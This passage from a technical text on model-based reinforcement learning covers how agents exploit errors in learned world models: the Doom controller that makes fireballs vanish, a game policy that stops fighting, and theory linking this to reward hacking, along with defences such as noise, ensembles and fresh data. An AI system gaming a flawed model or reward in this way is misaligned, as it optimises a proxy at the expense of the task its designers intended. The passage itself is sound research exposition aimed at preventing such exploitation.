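In the first experiments, the controller found ways of moving that would not work in the real game. During some imagined games, its movements kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, they made it disappear.

One of Ha and Schmidhuber's two explanations is that the controller reaches situations unlike any in the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. Random players rarely make the same deliberate movements for long, so the training data contained few examples of what follows them.

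The other explanation concerns the model's memory. The imagined game consists only of the latent state and this memory, so a fireball is just a pattern in those numbers. The controller reads the whole memory and changes it with every action. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine. The controller can therefore learn which actions put the memory into a state that no fireball follows. In the real game, the recurrent model still runs alongside and supplies its memory to the controller, but Doom's own code produces the fireballs, so changing the memory doesn't affect them.

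The experiment does not show how much each explanation contributes. One way to find out would be to train a Doom controller that sees only the 64 numbers of the latent state. Ha and Schmidhuber made this comparison in a car-racing game, but they trained the controller in the real environment, to test whether the memory improved driving. The average score rose from 632 without the memory to 906 with it, just above the 900 needed to solve the task. Hiding the memory might make a model harder to exploit, but the agent could lose much of its skill.

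Ha and Schmidhuber wanted the agent to survive and scored it on survival, so the reward was not at fault. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, accordingly classes the case as exploiting a flaw in the environment rather than the objective. In the terms used for the gridworld, the whole gap between predicted and true score comes from mispredicted states.

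### Turning up the temperature

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the imagined game more random. They borrowed a setting called temperature, written τ, from Ha and Eck (2017), in *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*, who used it to vary the output of a program that draws. It changes the weight π and variance σ² of each bell curve as follows:

π → π^(1/τ), rescaled so that the weights again add up to 1, and σ² → τσ².

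At τ = 1, the program samples from the model as trained. Raising τ gives unlikely events more weight and widens the curves, and lowering it does the opposite.

Suppose there are only two curves, and the trained model gives a 2% chance per step that a monster fires. At τ = 1, the odds against firing are 49 to 1, so a monster fires about once every 50 steps. At τ = 0.5, the odds against firing become 49² to 1, or 2,401 to 1, so a monster fires about once every 2,400 steps, which is longer than the longest game. At τ = 0.1, the monsters effectively never fire. At τ = 1.15, they fire about every 30 steps, and at τ = 1.3, about every 21.

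Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game. The ± figures give the standard deviation between games.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |
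| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

In the first row (τ = 0.10), the monsters hold their fire whatever the agent does, so almost any controller gets a near-perfect score in the learned game and the search doesn't select for dodging. This row is the most striking, but it doesn't really show a search finding a clever exploit. The controller's score in the real game is about what one would expect if it had learned nothing. It is slightly below the random player's 210, but if both averages come from 100 games, the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors and could be chance.

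The row for τ = 1.00 is better evidence of exploitation. The monsters do fire at this setting, so there is something to learn, yet the controller still scores 277 steps more in the model than in the real game. At 1.15 the imagined game is harder than the real one, and the controller scores higher in the real game than in the model. Its real-game score rises from 868 to 1092 between the two settings. That is about three standard errors, so luck in the test games is unlikely to explain it, although the figures don't show how much the result would vary if the whole training were repeated. Ha's released code uses τ = 1.25 and averages over 900 in the real game, which suggests that the setting need not be exact.

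### Why noise blocks the exploit

To use an exploit like the vanishing fireballs, the controller has to steer the model's memory into a particular condition and keep it there. Random variation in every predicted latent state repeatedly pushes the memory out of that condition. For example, if the exploit works only when the memory stays in a narrow range for 50 steps in a row, and each step succeeds with probability 0.99, it works in 61% of games. At 0.95 it works in only 8%, and a controller that relies on it gets a poor average over its 16 games. The randomness affects dodging less, because a controller that reacts to each fireball can correct for small surprises.

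A recent experiment supports the idea that fixed errors are the easiest to exploit. *Planners Exploit Deterministic Error* (2026) studied world models whose numbers had been rounded to a few bits to save computation. Across 19 combinations of robot task and precision where rounding did harm, the planner lost 44.6 points on average with ordinary rounding. Adding random noise to the rounding and redrawing it at each iteration of the search cut the loss to 4.0 points. Noise redrawn only once per episode didn't help (the loss was 50.1 points), presumably because the search could adapt to it as to any fixed error. In tests on a larger model, as in Doom, planning worked better in the less accurate version. The ordinary version predicted latent states 31% to 45% more accurately than the noisy one but still lost between 12 and 99 points.

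With too much noise, fireballs move so erratically that the agent sometimes dies whatever it does. Good and bad controllers then get similar scores, so the search has little basis for choosing between them. At τ = 1.30, the controller barely passed the 750-step mark, though its results varied much less from game to game, which Ha and Schmidhuber attribute to a less risky strategy.

The second problem is that a controller can come to depend on the noise. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey found this in 1995 with a small two-wheeled robot, as they reported in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. They evolved controllers in a hand-written simulator with no noise, with noise matched to measurements of the real robot, and with twice that amount. One controller evolved without noise circled the arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot turned slightly differently each time, and it ran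 into things. One controller evolved with double noise was meant to drive towards a lamp, but it moved forward only when noise happened to raise both light sensors' readings at once. On the real robot it jittered on the spot. Jakobi and colleagues rated how closely behaviour in the simulator matched reality. For light-seeking, the average was 5.6 out of 10 without noise, 7.8 with the measured amount and 5.4 with double.

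The realistic amount of noise worked best in the robot experiment. In Doom, somewhat more randomness than the trained model's own level (τ = 1) worked better. Jakobi and colleagues had suggested that noise beyond the realistic level might mask a simulator's mistakes, but their results on that point were inconclusive.

Temperature is a crude tool for this purpose because it scales up whatever randomness the model already predicts, equally in familiar and unfamiliar situations. If the model wrongly puts nearly all the weight on one narrow curve, a temperature of 1.15 changes its predictions very little. Ensembles instead get randomness from the disagreement between separately trained models, which tends to be largest where data are scarce.

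### Choosing the temperature takes the real game

Ha and Schmidhuber describe temperature as controlling a "tradeoff between realism and exploitability", and the best temperature can't be found using the model alone. The score in the model falls steadily as the temperature rises, so choosing the highest score would select 0.10, the setting with the worst score in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber found that 1.15 was best by running the trained controllers in Doom.

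*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents the 1092 result as achieved without any contact with the real game after the initial data collection. That is true of the controller's weights, but the temperature was chosen by testing five settings in the real game. These tests took about 500 games, compared with 10,000 for the training data. Picking the best of the five averages also introduces a small optimizer's curse, but even if all five settings had been equally good, this would have inflated the best average by only about 65 steps, so the agent would still have solved the level. On a physical robot or in a hospital, however, 500 trials of controllers that may fail badly could be unacceptable.

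A world model's prediction error does not reliably show how well policies trained in it will perform in the real environment. *Neural Fields as World Models* (2026) trained ball-catching policies inside two frozen world models with similar prediction losses, then tested them in the real physics simulator. Policies caught 81.5% of the balls when trained in the model that kept the layout of the visual field, but only 46.0% when trained in the one that combined an image encoder with a recurrent network, much as in the Doom agent.

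### Going back for more data

Random play was enough to train a model of Take Cover, but in a harder game a random player would never reach most of what the agent needs to learn about. For such games, the longer version of the Doom paper, Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), proposes a loop:

1. Start with an untrained model and controller.
2. Run the controller in the real environment and record what happens.
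3. Train the model on the recordings, and train the controller inside the model.
4. If the task is not yet solved, return to step 2.

The loop should also reduce exploitation. If a controller that had learned to make fireballs vanish played the real game, the recordings would show the fireballs still coming, and the trick would no longer work in the retrained model. The controller might then find another error, which the next round of recordings would expose. Ha and Schmidhuber also suggested rewarding the controller for reaching situations that the model predicts badly, so that it collects the data the model lacks. They did not test any of this on Doom, where a single pass was enough, and they warned that a small recurrent network might forget earlier training as it learned from new data. Later agents trained inside learned models, such as Dreamer, do keep collecting data as they learn.

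*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) applied a continuous version of the loop to a battle game with ten heroes. The policy trained in imagined games 1,400 ticks long, and it too exploited the model, by gradually ceasing to fight. Its kills, deaths and wins in real games fell together, but no measurement inside the model revealed the problem. Retraining the model on the policy's newest real games raised the real win rate by 9.2 percentage points (interval 3.5 to 14.7) compared with the same training method without retraining. A second safeguard kept the policy close to the best version so far, which a new candidate could replace only by winning real games. The resulting policy won 70.2% of its real games on one of the two sides. It won through lanes and towers, which the model represented well, rather than through stuns, timed healing and quick kills, which the model represented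 poorly.

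## What has been proved about planning with a wrong model

Ha and Schmidhuber could not tell from a controller's score in the imagined game how well it would do in Doom. Theorists instead assume a limit on how wrong the model's predictions are, then work out how badly a planner can go wrong and how far ahead it can safely look.

### How far off a predicted value can be

The basic result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. It compares a policy's value in the model with its value in the real environment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). The model error δ is the largest share of probability, over all states and actions, that the model puts on the wrong next states. If a push topples a block 30% of the time and the model predicts 31%, the error for that push is 0.01.

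When the reward function is correct, the original lemma limits the gap between the two values to γδ/(1−γ)², which grows roughly with the square of the horizon. A reward head that is wrong by at most e adds at most e/(1−γ), which grows linearly with the horizon.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this limit is much too high for long horizons. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05 it comes to 495, although no value can exceed 100. The usual proof adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step, and before long it has misplaced more probability than there is. Lobel and Parr track what the model still gets right. After one step, the real and predicted distributions overlap by at least 1 − δ, and after t steps by at least (1−δ)^t. The overlapping part earns the same reward in both, and the rest can differ by at most 1 per step. The gap is therefore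 at most

B = Σ γ^t [1 − (1−δ)^t] = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−δ)).

In the same example, B is 83. This formula can't be improved, because in some problems the error is exactly B. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the model wrongly predicts a chance δ at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward. The predicted value is then too low by exactly B, as if the planner had used a smaller discount factor.

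The lemma also limits how much a planner can lose by using the wrong model. At worst, the model's estimate is B too low for the best policy and B too high for the one the planner chooses, so the chosen policy is at most 2B worse than the best. The lemma covers all policies at once, so a wider search cannot raise the loss above 2B, whereas the overestimate in the optimizer's curse keeps growing with the number of plans. At γ = 0.99, a model error of 0.0001 limits the loss to about 2 out of a possible 100. An error of 0.01 guarantees almost nothing, because the limit is then 99.5.

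### When the model reverses a ranking

A large error in value need not do any harm. If a model overrated every policy by 5, the planner would still choose the right one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation by rankings. Two transition models, one of which may be the real environment, are exploitable relative to a task and a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

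J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π′) > J₂(π),

where J₁ and J₂ are the values under the two models. Two kinds of model pair escape trivially. In equivalent pairs, both models rank all policies in the same order, and in trivial pairs at least one model gives every policy the same value. The main theorem states that every other pair is exploitable on any policy set that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all policies sufficiently close to it.

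The proof can be pictured geometrically. In a problem with two states and two actions, a policy is a point in a square, and its coordinates are the probabilities of taking the first action in each state. Under each model, the policy's value is the height of a landscape over the square, and the gradient points in the steepest uphill direction. If the two models' gradients differ in direction at some point, some path leads uphill in one landscape and downhill in the other.

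Two policies can form a reversed pair even when the gradients differ by only ten degrees. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0.985, 0.174), a small step of size t along (0.1, −1) raises the first value by about 0.1t and lowers the second by about 0.075t, so the policies at the two ends of the step are such a pair.

This can be avoided only if the gradients point in exactly the same direction throughout the open set. In a finite problem, a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and if the gradients of two such functions point the same way throughout a small region, they cannot diverge elsewhere. The two value functions would then have the same contour lines over the whole square and rank every policy the same way. That would make the models equivalent, which the theorem rules out.

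The theorem covers the policies that a competent learning algorithm would produce, so the reversed pairs are not limited to absurd policies. The near-optimal policies contain an open set, because if a policy is well within some margin of the optimum, so are all policies very close to it. The nearly deterministic policies, which usually take one action and occasionally explore, also contain an open set.

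### A faulty model as a faulty reward

The definition follows one for reward functions in Skalse, Howe and colleagues' *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a true reward and its stand-in hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom never reverses a ranking, but one that counts only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

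Any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. A policy's value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward for each pair times the discounted number of visits to it. If π is really better than π′ but the model prefers π′, we can define a new reward for each pair as the discounted visits of π′ minus those of π, both counted in the real environment. For example, if π makes 6 visits to pair A and 4 to pair B, and π′ makes 3 and 7, the new reward is −3 for A and +3 for B. Then π′ scores 12 and π scores −6, so the new reward reverses the true ranking, as the model did. But building this reward requires already knowing which two policies the model misranks, and the reward need not reproduce the model's other mistakes, so the construction is of little use for finding the model's mistakes.

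An error in the reward cannot always be converted into an error in the model. Suppose the true reward function rewards pressing a left button, but a faulty one rewards pressing a right button instead. The faulty function reverses the ranking of the policies "always left" and "always right". No error in predicting what happens after a press could reverse that ranking, because neither policy's reward depends on what happens after the press.

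The two problems also differ when the planner has only finitely many policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues proved that in this case every reward function has an unhackable stand-in that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. The proof gradually changes the reward towards its opposite. Two policies must tie in value before their order can reverse, and the stand-in is the reward at the first tie.

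This argument fails for transition models. A transition model has no opposite, because probabilities cannot be negative, and values do not change in proportion to transition probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample with two states, equally likely at the start, each with one correct action that gives a reward of 1. The three available policies act correctly in both states, in one, or in neither. Under any transition model, the first policy gets the maximum reward, the third gets nothing, and the second falls in between. All models are therefore equivalent, so no safe, non-equivalent model exists. The example disproves the guarantee for transition models, but it contains no exploitation, since any model would lead the planner to the best policy. Whether some extra condition would restore the guarantee is an open question. Even for rewards, the guarantee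 establishes only that a safe proxy reward exists, and the one a designer has written down may be hackable.

### The safe horizon

Since some reversal is nearly unavoidable, the useful question is how large it can be. Two models are ε-exploitable if one prefers π to π′ by more than ε and the other prefers π′ to π by more than ε. For this to happen, the two models' values for π and π′ must differ by more than 2ε in total. Each policy can contribute at most B, so nothing of the kind is possible while B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for the horizon gives the longest one at which the guarantee holds:

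H = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

For ε = 1, the most reward the agent can earn in one step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. In the last column of the table, the tolerance is instead 10% of the largest possible return, which gives H = 1 + 1/(9δ).

| Model error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Matching γ | Safe horizon for a 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.91 | 12 |
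| 0.001 | 33 | 0.97 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.99 | 1,112 |

With the tolerance fixed at ε = 1, a model a hundred times more accurate lets the planner look only about nine times further ahead. This is partly because the tolerance becomes stricter as the horizon grows: ε = 1 is 9% of the largest possible return at 11 steps, but 1% at 101 steps.

The formula is exact in the worst case. In one example, a state gives a reward of 1 per step, and one action is safe while the other has a probability δ of ending the reward permanently. The model swaps the two actions, so the planner picks the risky one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, its expected discounted return is about 50, compared with 100 for the safe action.

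In ordinary cases, ranking reversals can be much smaller than the theorem's limit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the two in a three-state problem with γ = 0.9, for policies that use the same action probabilities in every state. A computer search found two models that reverse rankings, one by up to 0.66, against a limit of 8.79, and the other by up to 4.35, against a limit of 8.52. Another model, with δ = 0.14, reversed no rankings, although its limit was 5.58.

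A harder limitation is that the model's single worst prediction sets δ. The gridworld model that turned rocks into diamonds at the north wall predicted every other move correctly, but it gave probability 1 to a false outcome there, so its δ is 1. The safe horizon falls to 1 + ε, barely more than one step for small ε. Any model that predicts one exact, real-valued latent state also has a δ of 1 if a prediction is off by even the sixth decimal place, because all its probability is then on the wrong state.

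For such models, the error has to be measured as a distance. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove a limit of this kind, with separate terms for errors in the reward head and in the predicted states. It requires γL(1+K) < 1, where γ is the discount factor, L is the factor by which one step can stretch a difference between two states, and K measures how sharply the policy reacts to such a difference. A system that stretches differences by a factor of 1.1 per step, as a balanced pole might, fails the condition at γ = 0.99 even with K = 0. In 525 small test problems that met the conditions, the limit always held, but in the median case it was about 65 times the actual gap.

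### Shorter horizons when data are scarce

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, had already explained why a planner with a poor model may do better by looking less far ahead. They separate the discount factor that defines the task from the one the planner uses, γ. Lowering γ reduces the number of policies that could be optimal for at least one transition model. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 deterministic policies. At γ = 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state can be optimal, assuming no ties. As γ approaches 1, at least 256 policies can be. A short horizon works like a limit on complexity in ordinary machine learning because it gives the planner fewer ways to fit noise in its data.

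Their upper bound on the planner's loss is the sum of two parts. For rewards of at most 1, the first is the task's horizon minus the planner's horizon, which accounts for the later rewards the planner ignores. The second is the planner's horizon squared, times a factor that falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. A longer planning horizon lowers the first part and raises the second, so the bound is smallest at an intermediate horizon, which gets longer as data accumulate. The bound is very loose, though. For 10 states, 2 actions, a task horizon of 100 and 95% confidence, even with 100,000 samples of every action in every state, it is smallest at a horizon of about 30 steps and still allows a loss of 85 out of a possible 100.

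The experiments are more persuasive than the numbers in the theorem. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size, fitted models to between 5 and 50 short recordings, and tried a range of discount factors. The task's own factor was 0.99, but the best one for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps, and it rose with the amount of data. They could also choose it by cross-validation, fitting a model to part of the data and testing its policy in a model fitted to the rest. This came close to the best fixed factor at each sample size without any new trials in the environment, which the Doom agent's temperature had required. (With very little data the test is biased, because the second model is wrong too.)

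*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that, for several methods that use bootstrapping, lowering the discount factor is exactly equivalent to adding a penalty term to the training objective, as regularization does elsewhere in machine learning. How well this works depends heavily on the size and distribution of the data.

Jiang's first term also shows a limitation of the safe horizon theorem, which uses a single γ for planning and for judging the result. If the task's γ is 0.99 and the planner lowers its own to 0.91 to stay within the safe horizon, the guarantee covers only returns discounted at 0.91, and the task's return may still be worse. A reward 50 steps away has a weight of 0.61 in the task but less than 0.01 in the plan.

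Cutting off a search after a fixed number of steps involves a similar trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the CEM search depth of trained models on four control tasks. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, scores on three of the tasks were 9% to 86% lower than at the usual 6 steps.

But a short rollout does not always mean a short horizon, because many agents simulate only a few steps and then add a learned estimate of all later reward, leaving γ unchanged. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, found that rollouts of 64 to 512 steps reduced overestimation and that short ones failed badly. With γ = 0.99, the estimate's weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.13 after 200, so long rollouts help if the estimate is more inflated than the model's predicted rewards. To keep the predictions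 usable, Ni and colleagues stopped each rollout when the model became too uncertain.

### From a reversed pair to a failed plan

The inevitability theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but it gives no reason to expect that a planner will encounter the pair or lose much if it does. Skalse and colleagues make the same caveat about rewards, writing that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition, like the one for models, is symmetric, so it also counts cases where the planner underrates an excellent policy. An agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, and a reward that undervalues that policy does little harm.

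*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses the path a search takes when the reward is faulty but the environment is known. The possible visit counts form a many-sided solid, and each reward defines a direction through it. Moving in the faulty reward's direction may raise the true reward for a while. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn, and each turn may send it in a direction that lowers the true reward. This explains why performance often improves and later collapses. The analysis doesn't carry over directly to a faulty transition model, because that changes the visit counts themselves.

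Experiments with learned models give mixed evidence on whether gradient-based planning makes exploitation worse. The longer the gradient search in *CriticJEPA* ran, the more the model overrated its plans. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared gradient-based and sampling planners on the same models and found that they all overrated their plans by similar amounts, 2.05 to 2.19 when looking 10 steps ahead and 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. Some of this came from a value estimate that was optimistic by design. The purely gradient-based planner was the most optimistic at 30 steps, but adding a sampling stage removed any sign of extra exploitation.

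A more practical definition would count only reversals that leave the agent worse off than some sensible baseline. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking this way. In its traffic example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, and a policy that optimises speed is hacking if it makes commutes longer than they are under typical human driving. For a world model, the natural baseline would be the policy that collected the training data.

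Worst-case error also can't be measured from a test set, which gives only the average error on the states it contains. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) instead derives guarantees from good average prediction, but the average has to cover the states that the new controller visits. Even then, objective mismatch remains a problem. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) found that planning gains followed a measure based on decisions more closely than they followed prediction error.

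*Dual-Frontier* (2026) compares only two policies, such as the agent's current policy and a proposed replacement. It computes a lower limit on the replacement's advantage across every world the agent considers plausible. If the limit is above zero, the replacement is better in all of those worlds, and the result needs no correction for the number of policies searched. This guarantee applies to the real world only if it is among the plausible ones. If all the models omitted the same wall, for example, the method would certify a plan that runs into it.

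## Ensembles of models in simulated robot control

A guarantee like the one in *Dual-Frontier* covers only the worlds the agent considers plausible, so the agent needs a practical way to represent several of them. In robot control, researchers usually train an ensemble, a set of world models fitted to the same recordings. If a plan scores well in one model and badly in the rest, its high score is probably an error. Most of these experiments run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that stands in for the real world and that the learned models imitate. The agent can collect more data from the simulator at any time, so it can also correct its models by acting on their predictions.

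### Why the members disagree

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained five neural networks, each on its own resampled copy of the data. To make a copy from N recorded transitions, the program draws N at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so the copy repeats some transitions and leaves out about 37% of the recorded ones. Statisticians call this bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the bootstrapping of value estimates. Each network also starts from different random weights.

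Near the data, all five networks make nearly the same predictions, because different predictions would raise their training error. Far from the data, the training error doesn't constrain them, so how each network extrapolates depends on its starting weights and training sample.

Suppose five networks predict the angle of the pole on a cart one step ahead, in degrees from upright:

| Network | Familiar state, pole almost upright | Unfamiliar state, pole far over |
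|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 43 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 47 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 39 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 52 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 44 |
| Average | 2.0 | 45 |
| Disagreement | 0.005 | 23.5 |

The disagreement score is the variance of the networks' predictions, Σ(f_k − f̄)²/(K − 1), where f_k is the prediction of network k, f̄ is the average prediction and K is the number of networks. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this score. For the unfamiliar state, it is (4 + 4 + 36 + 49 + 1)/4 = 23.5, which is 4,700 times the score for the familiar state.

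If the pole counts as dropped beyond 50 degrees and dropping it carries a penalty of 100, a planner that uses only the third network predicts no penalty in the unfamiliar state, while a planner that averages the penalty over all five networks predicts 20.

A network can also predict a bell curve instead of a single number. The width of the curve then represents randomness in the environment, while disagreement between networks represents epistemic uncertainty. Chua and colleagues point out that the width cannot also represent epistemic uncertainty, because it takes arbitrary values far from the training data.

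### A policy tested in every model

In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated swimming robot using a single learned model. The robot alternated between collecting data, refitting its model and training its policy inside the model. By the end of each round of policy training, the predicted return had risen and the real return had fallen. Standard protections against overfitting were not enough, because they keep a model accurate on data like its training data, and the policy was moving away from those data.

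Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization (ME-TRPO) trains the policy in several models at once. At every imagined step, the program picks one model at random to predict the next state. If a trick that exploits model error works in only one of five models, it has a one in five chance of working at any step, and about a one in ten million chance of working ten steps in a row.

The program also uses the models to determine when to stop updating the policy. After every five updates, it tests the new policy in each model separately and continues only while the policy improves in more than 70% of them, or at least four if there are five models. If the policy keeps failing this test for 25 updates, the agent goes back to the real environment for more data.

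With about a hundredth of the data, ME-TRPO performed as well on six tasks as leading model-free methods, which learn from real trials without a world model. Performance improved as Kurutach and colleagues increased the number of models from one to 5, 10 and 20. But the tasks lasted only 100 or 200 steps, and learning to control a simulated humanoid took about 100 hours on one graphics processor. Training the models generally took most of the running time.

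How the models are combined also matters. When Kurutach and colleagues used the average or median of five predictions, the policy still overfitted on Half Cheetah, a two-legged running robot. The policy could also exploit model errors when the same model was used for a whole episode. Surprisingly, using the policy's real performance to decide when to stop each round worked less well than using its performance across the ensemble. Stopping this way was too cautious, and the policy explored too little to collect good data for the models. Some exploitation may therefore be useful, provided that the agent can discover its mistakes without serious harm.

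### Planning with particles

Chua and colleagues used their five networks for decision-time planning in a method called PETS. To score a sequence of actions, the planner starts 20 imagined copies of the robot, called particles, in the current state. It passes each particle through one of the networks and draws the particle's next state from the bell curve that network predicts. The score is the average reward over all 20 particles. CEM searches for the best sequence, and the planner replans after every action.

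In one version, each particle stays with the same network throughout, which lets the planner separate two kinds of uncertainty. The spread among particles from the same network reflects randomness in the environment, and the spread between the networks' averages reflects lack of data. In the other version, a particle can change networks at every step.

PETS measures uncertainty but doesn't penalise it. Averaging a plan's score over five networks divides an error in one of them by five but doesn't remove it. If a plan scores 10 in four networks and mistakenly scores 60 in the fifth, its average is 20, and it beats a plan that scores 15 in all five.

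Even so, PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a widely used model-free method, in under 100 trials on all four tasks. On Half Cheetah it needed 125 times less data than PPO and 8 times less than soft actor-critic (SAC), a more efficient model-free method. However, the published learning curves show the best reward reached so far, so they would not show a temporary collapse in performance.

Disagreement between models accounted for only part of the gain. When Chua and colleagues compared types of model, an ensemble of bell-curve networks generally did best, followed by a single bell-curve network, an ensemble of point-prediction networks, and a single point-prediction network. The choice of model also mattered more than how the planner passed particles through it.

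### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, combined an ensemble with very short rollouts. Their method, MBPO, stores every state the agent reaches in the real environment. It repeatedly picks stored states at random, uses the ensemble to simulate k steps from each under the current policy, and trains the policy on the results with SAC. Tasks lasting 1,000 steps don't need 1,000-step rollouts, because the stored states supply starting points throughout the task.

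Janner and colleagues looked for the best k by bounding how far the new policy's true return can fall below its return in this mixed scheme, in which the old policy acts in the real world up to the branching point and the new one then acts in the model for k steps. The shortfall is at most

2r_max [γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1−γ)² + γ^k ε_π/(1−γ) + k ε_m/(1−γ)],

where r_max is the largest possible reward, ε_π measures how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error under the new policy. One more imagined step lowers the first two terms by γ^k ε_π/(1−γ) in total, because the branch depends less on the old policy. It raises the last term by ε_m/(1−γ). Longer rollouts therefore improve the bound as long as γ^k ε_π is greater than ε_m.

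Janner and colleagues knew the model's error only under the old policy, so their bound allowed for it to grow by 2ε_π under the new one. With that allowance, each extra model step always adds more error to the bound than it removes, and the best k is 0, which means not using the model at all. They then measured how quickly the error actually grows as the policy changes, and found that it grows more slowly when the model has more data. When the bound uses this measured growth and a realistic ε_m, the best k can be greater than zero.

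For example, with γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.09, the best rollout length is 11 steps. If rewards are at most 1, no return can exceed 100, but the bound on the shortfall is 2,000 without the model and 1,989 with 11-step rollouts. The formula therefore guarantees nothing here, though it suggests why short rollouts might help.

In experiments on Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. SAC didn't match MBPO even when it made as many updates per real step, using only real data. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but one-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.

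On Hopper, the finished policy's predicted and real returns matched closely, and across the tasks the models tended to underestimate real returns, the opposite of what exploitation would produce. Practical versions usually train on a mixture of imagined and real transitions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, puts the imagined share at roughly 5 to 20 times the real one and describes the real transitions as essential anchors against model bias. (Short rollouts also leave most of the return to a learned value estimate, which has side effects of its own.)

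### Correcting errors by acting on them

All three methods keep collecting data, a defence that a planner with fixed recordings lacks. They retrain their models on the data the agent collects by following its own plans, as in the loop that Ha and Schmidhuber proposed for harder games. The loop corrects the errors that affect the agent's choices, because those errors change where the agent goes and therefore what data it collects.

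The swimmer with a single model also collected new data and refitted its model after every round, but this was not enough. An ensemble makes each round less wasteful by ruling out many plans that exploit model errors before the robot tries them.

Some agents deliberately seek unfamiliar situations by adding the disagreement score to the reward, where a cautious planner would subtract it. This bonus shrinks as data arrive and the networks' predictions converge. Disagreement suits this purpose better than total uncertainty because it fades even where outcomes stay random, once the networks predict the same probabilities. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on PETS with PEARL, an emissions-reduction method that begins by seeking out the states with the highest predictive variance. Agents that cannot collect new data need a penalty for uncertainty instead, as in MOPO and MOReL.

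Unfamiliar situations are not always relevant to the task. In *Second Thoughts*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested Plan2Explore, which rewards disagreement among its models, on ten simulated manipulation tasks. It averaged 5% success, compared with 24% for DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer. On three tasks with a simulated hand, Plan2Explore did slightly better than DreamerV3, with 32% success compared with 26%.

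The loop also requires the agent to survive its mistakes. Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Learning to Race in Minutes*, ran the loop on a real robot, a small unicycle called the Mini Wheelbot. They first recorded one minute of safe driving by steering the robot with a joystick and an existing controller. The robot then ran its current policy and sent the recordings to a computing cluster, which retrained the ensemble and the policy and sent the new policy back. The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real driving and reached its best performance after 11 minutes, averaging 0.5 metres per second, compared with 0.15 for the existing controller. It had learned to use controlled slipping in fast corners, and such slipping is hard to reproduce in a simulator based on physical equations.

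This was a single training run, and the reward included a penalty for crashing or leaving the track. Because Subhasish and colleagues supplied the shape of the track, the program could penalize leaving it in imagined runs without the robot leaving the real track. Few dangers are so easy to specify in advance, and this loop cannot be used for a car that has to hit a pedestrian before its model predicts the collision correctly.

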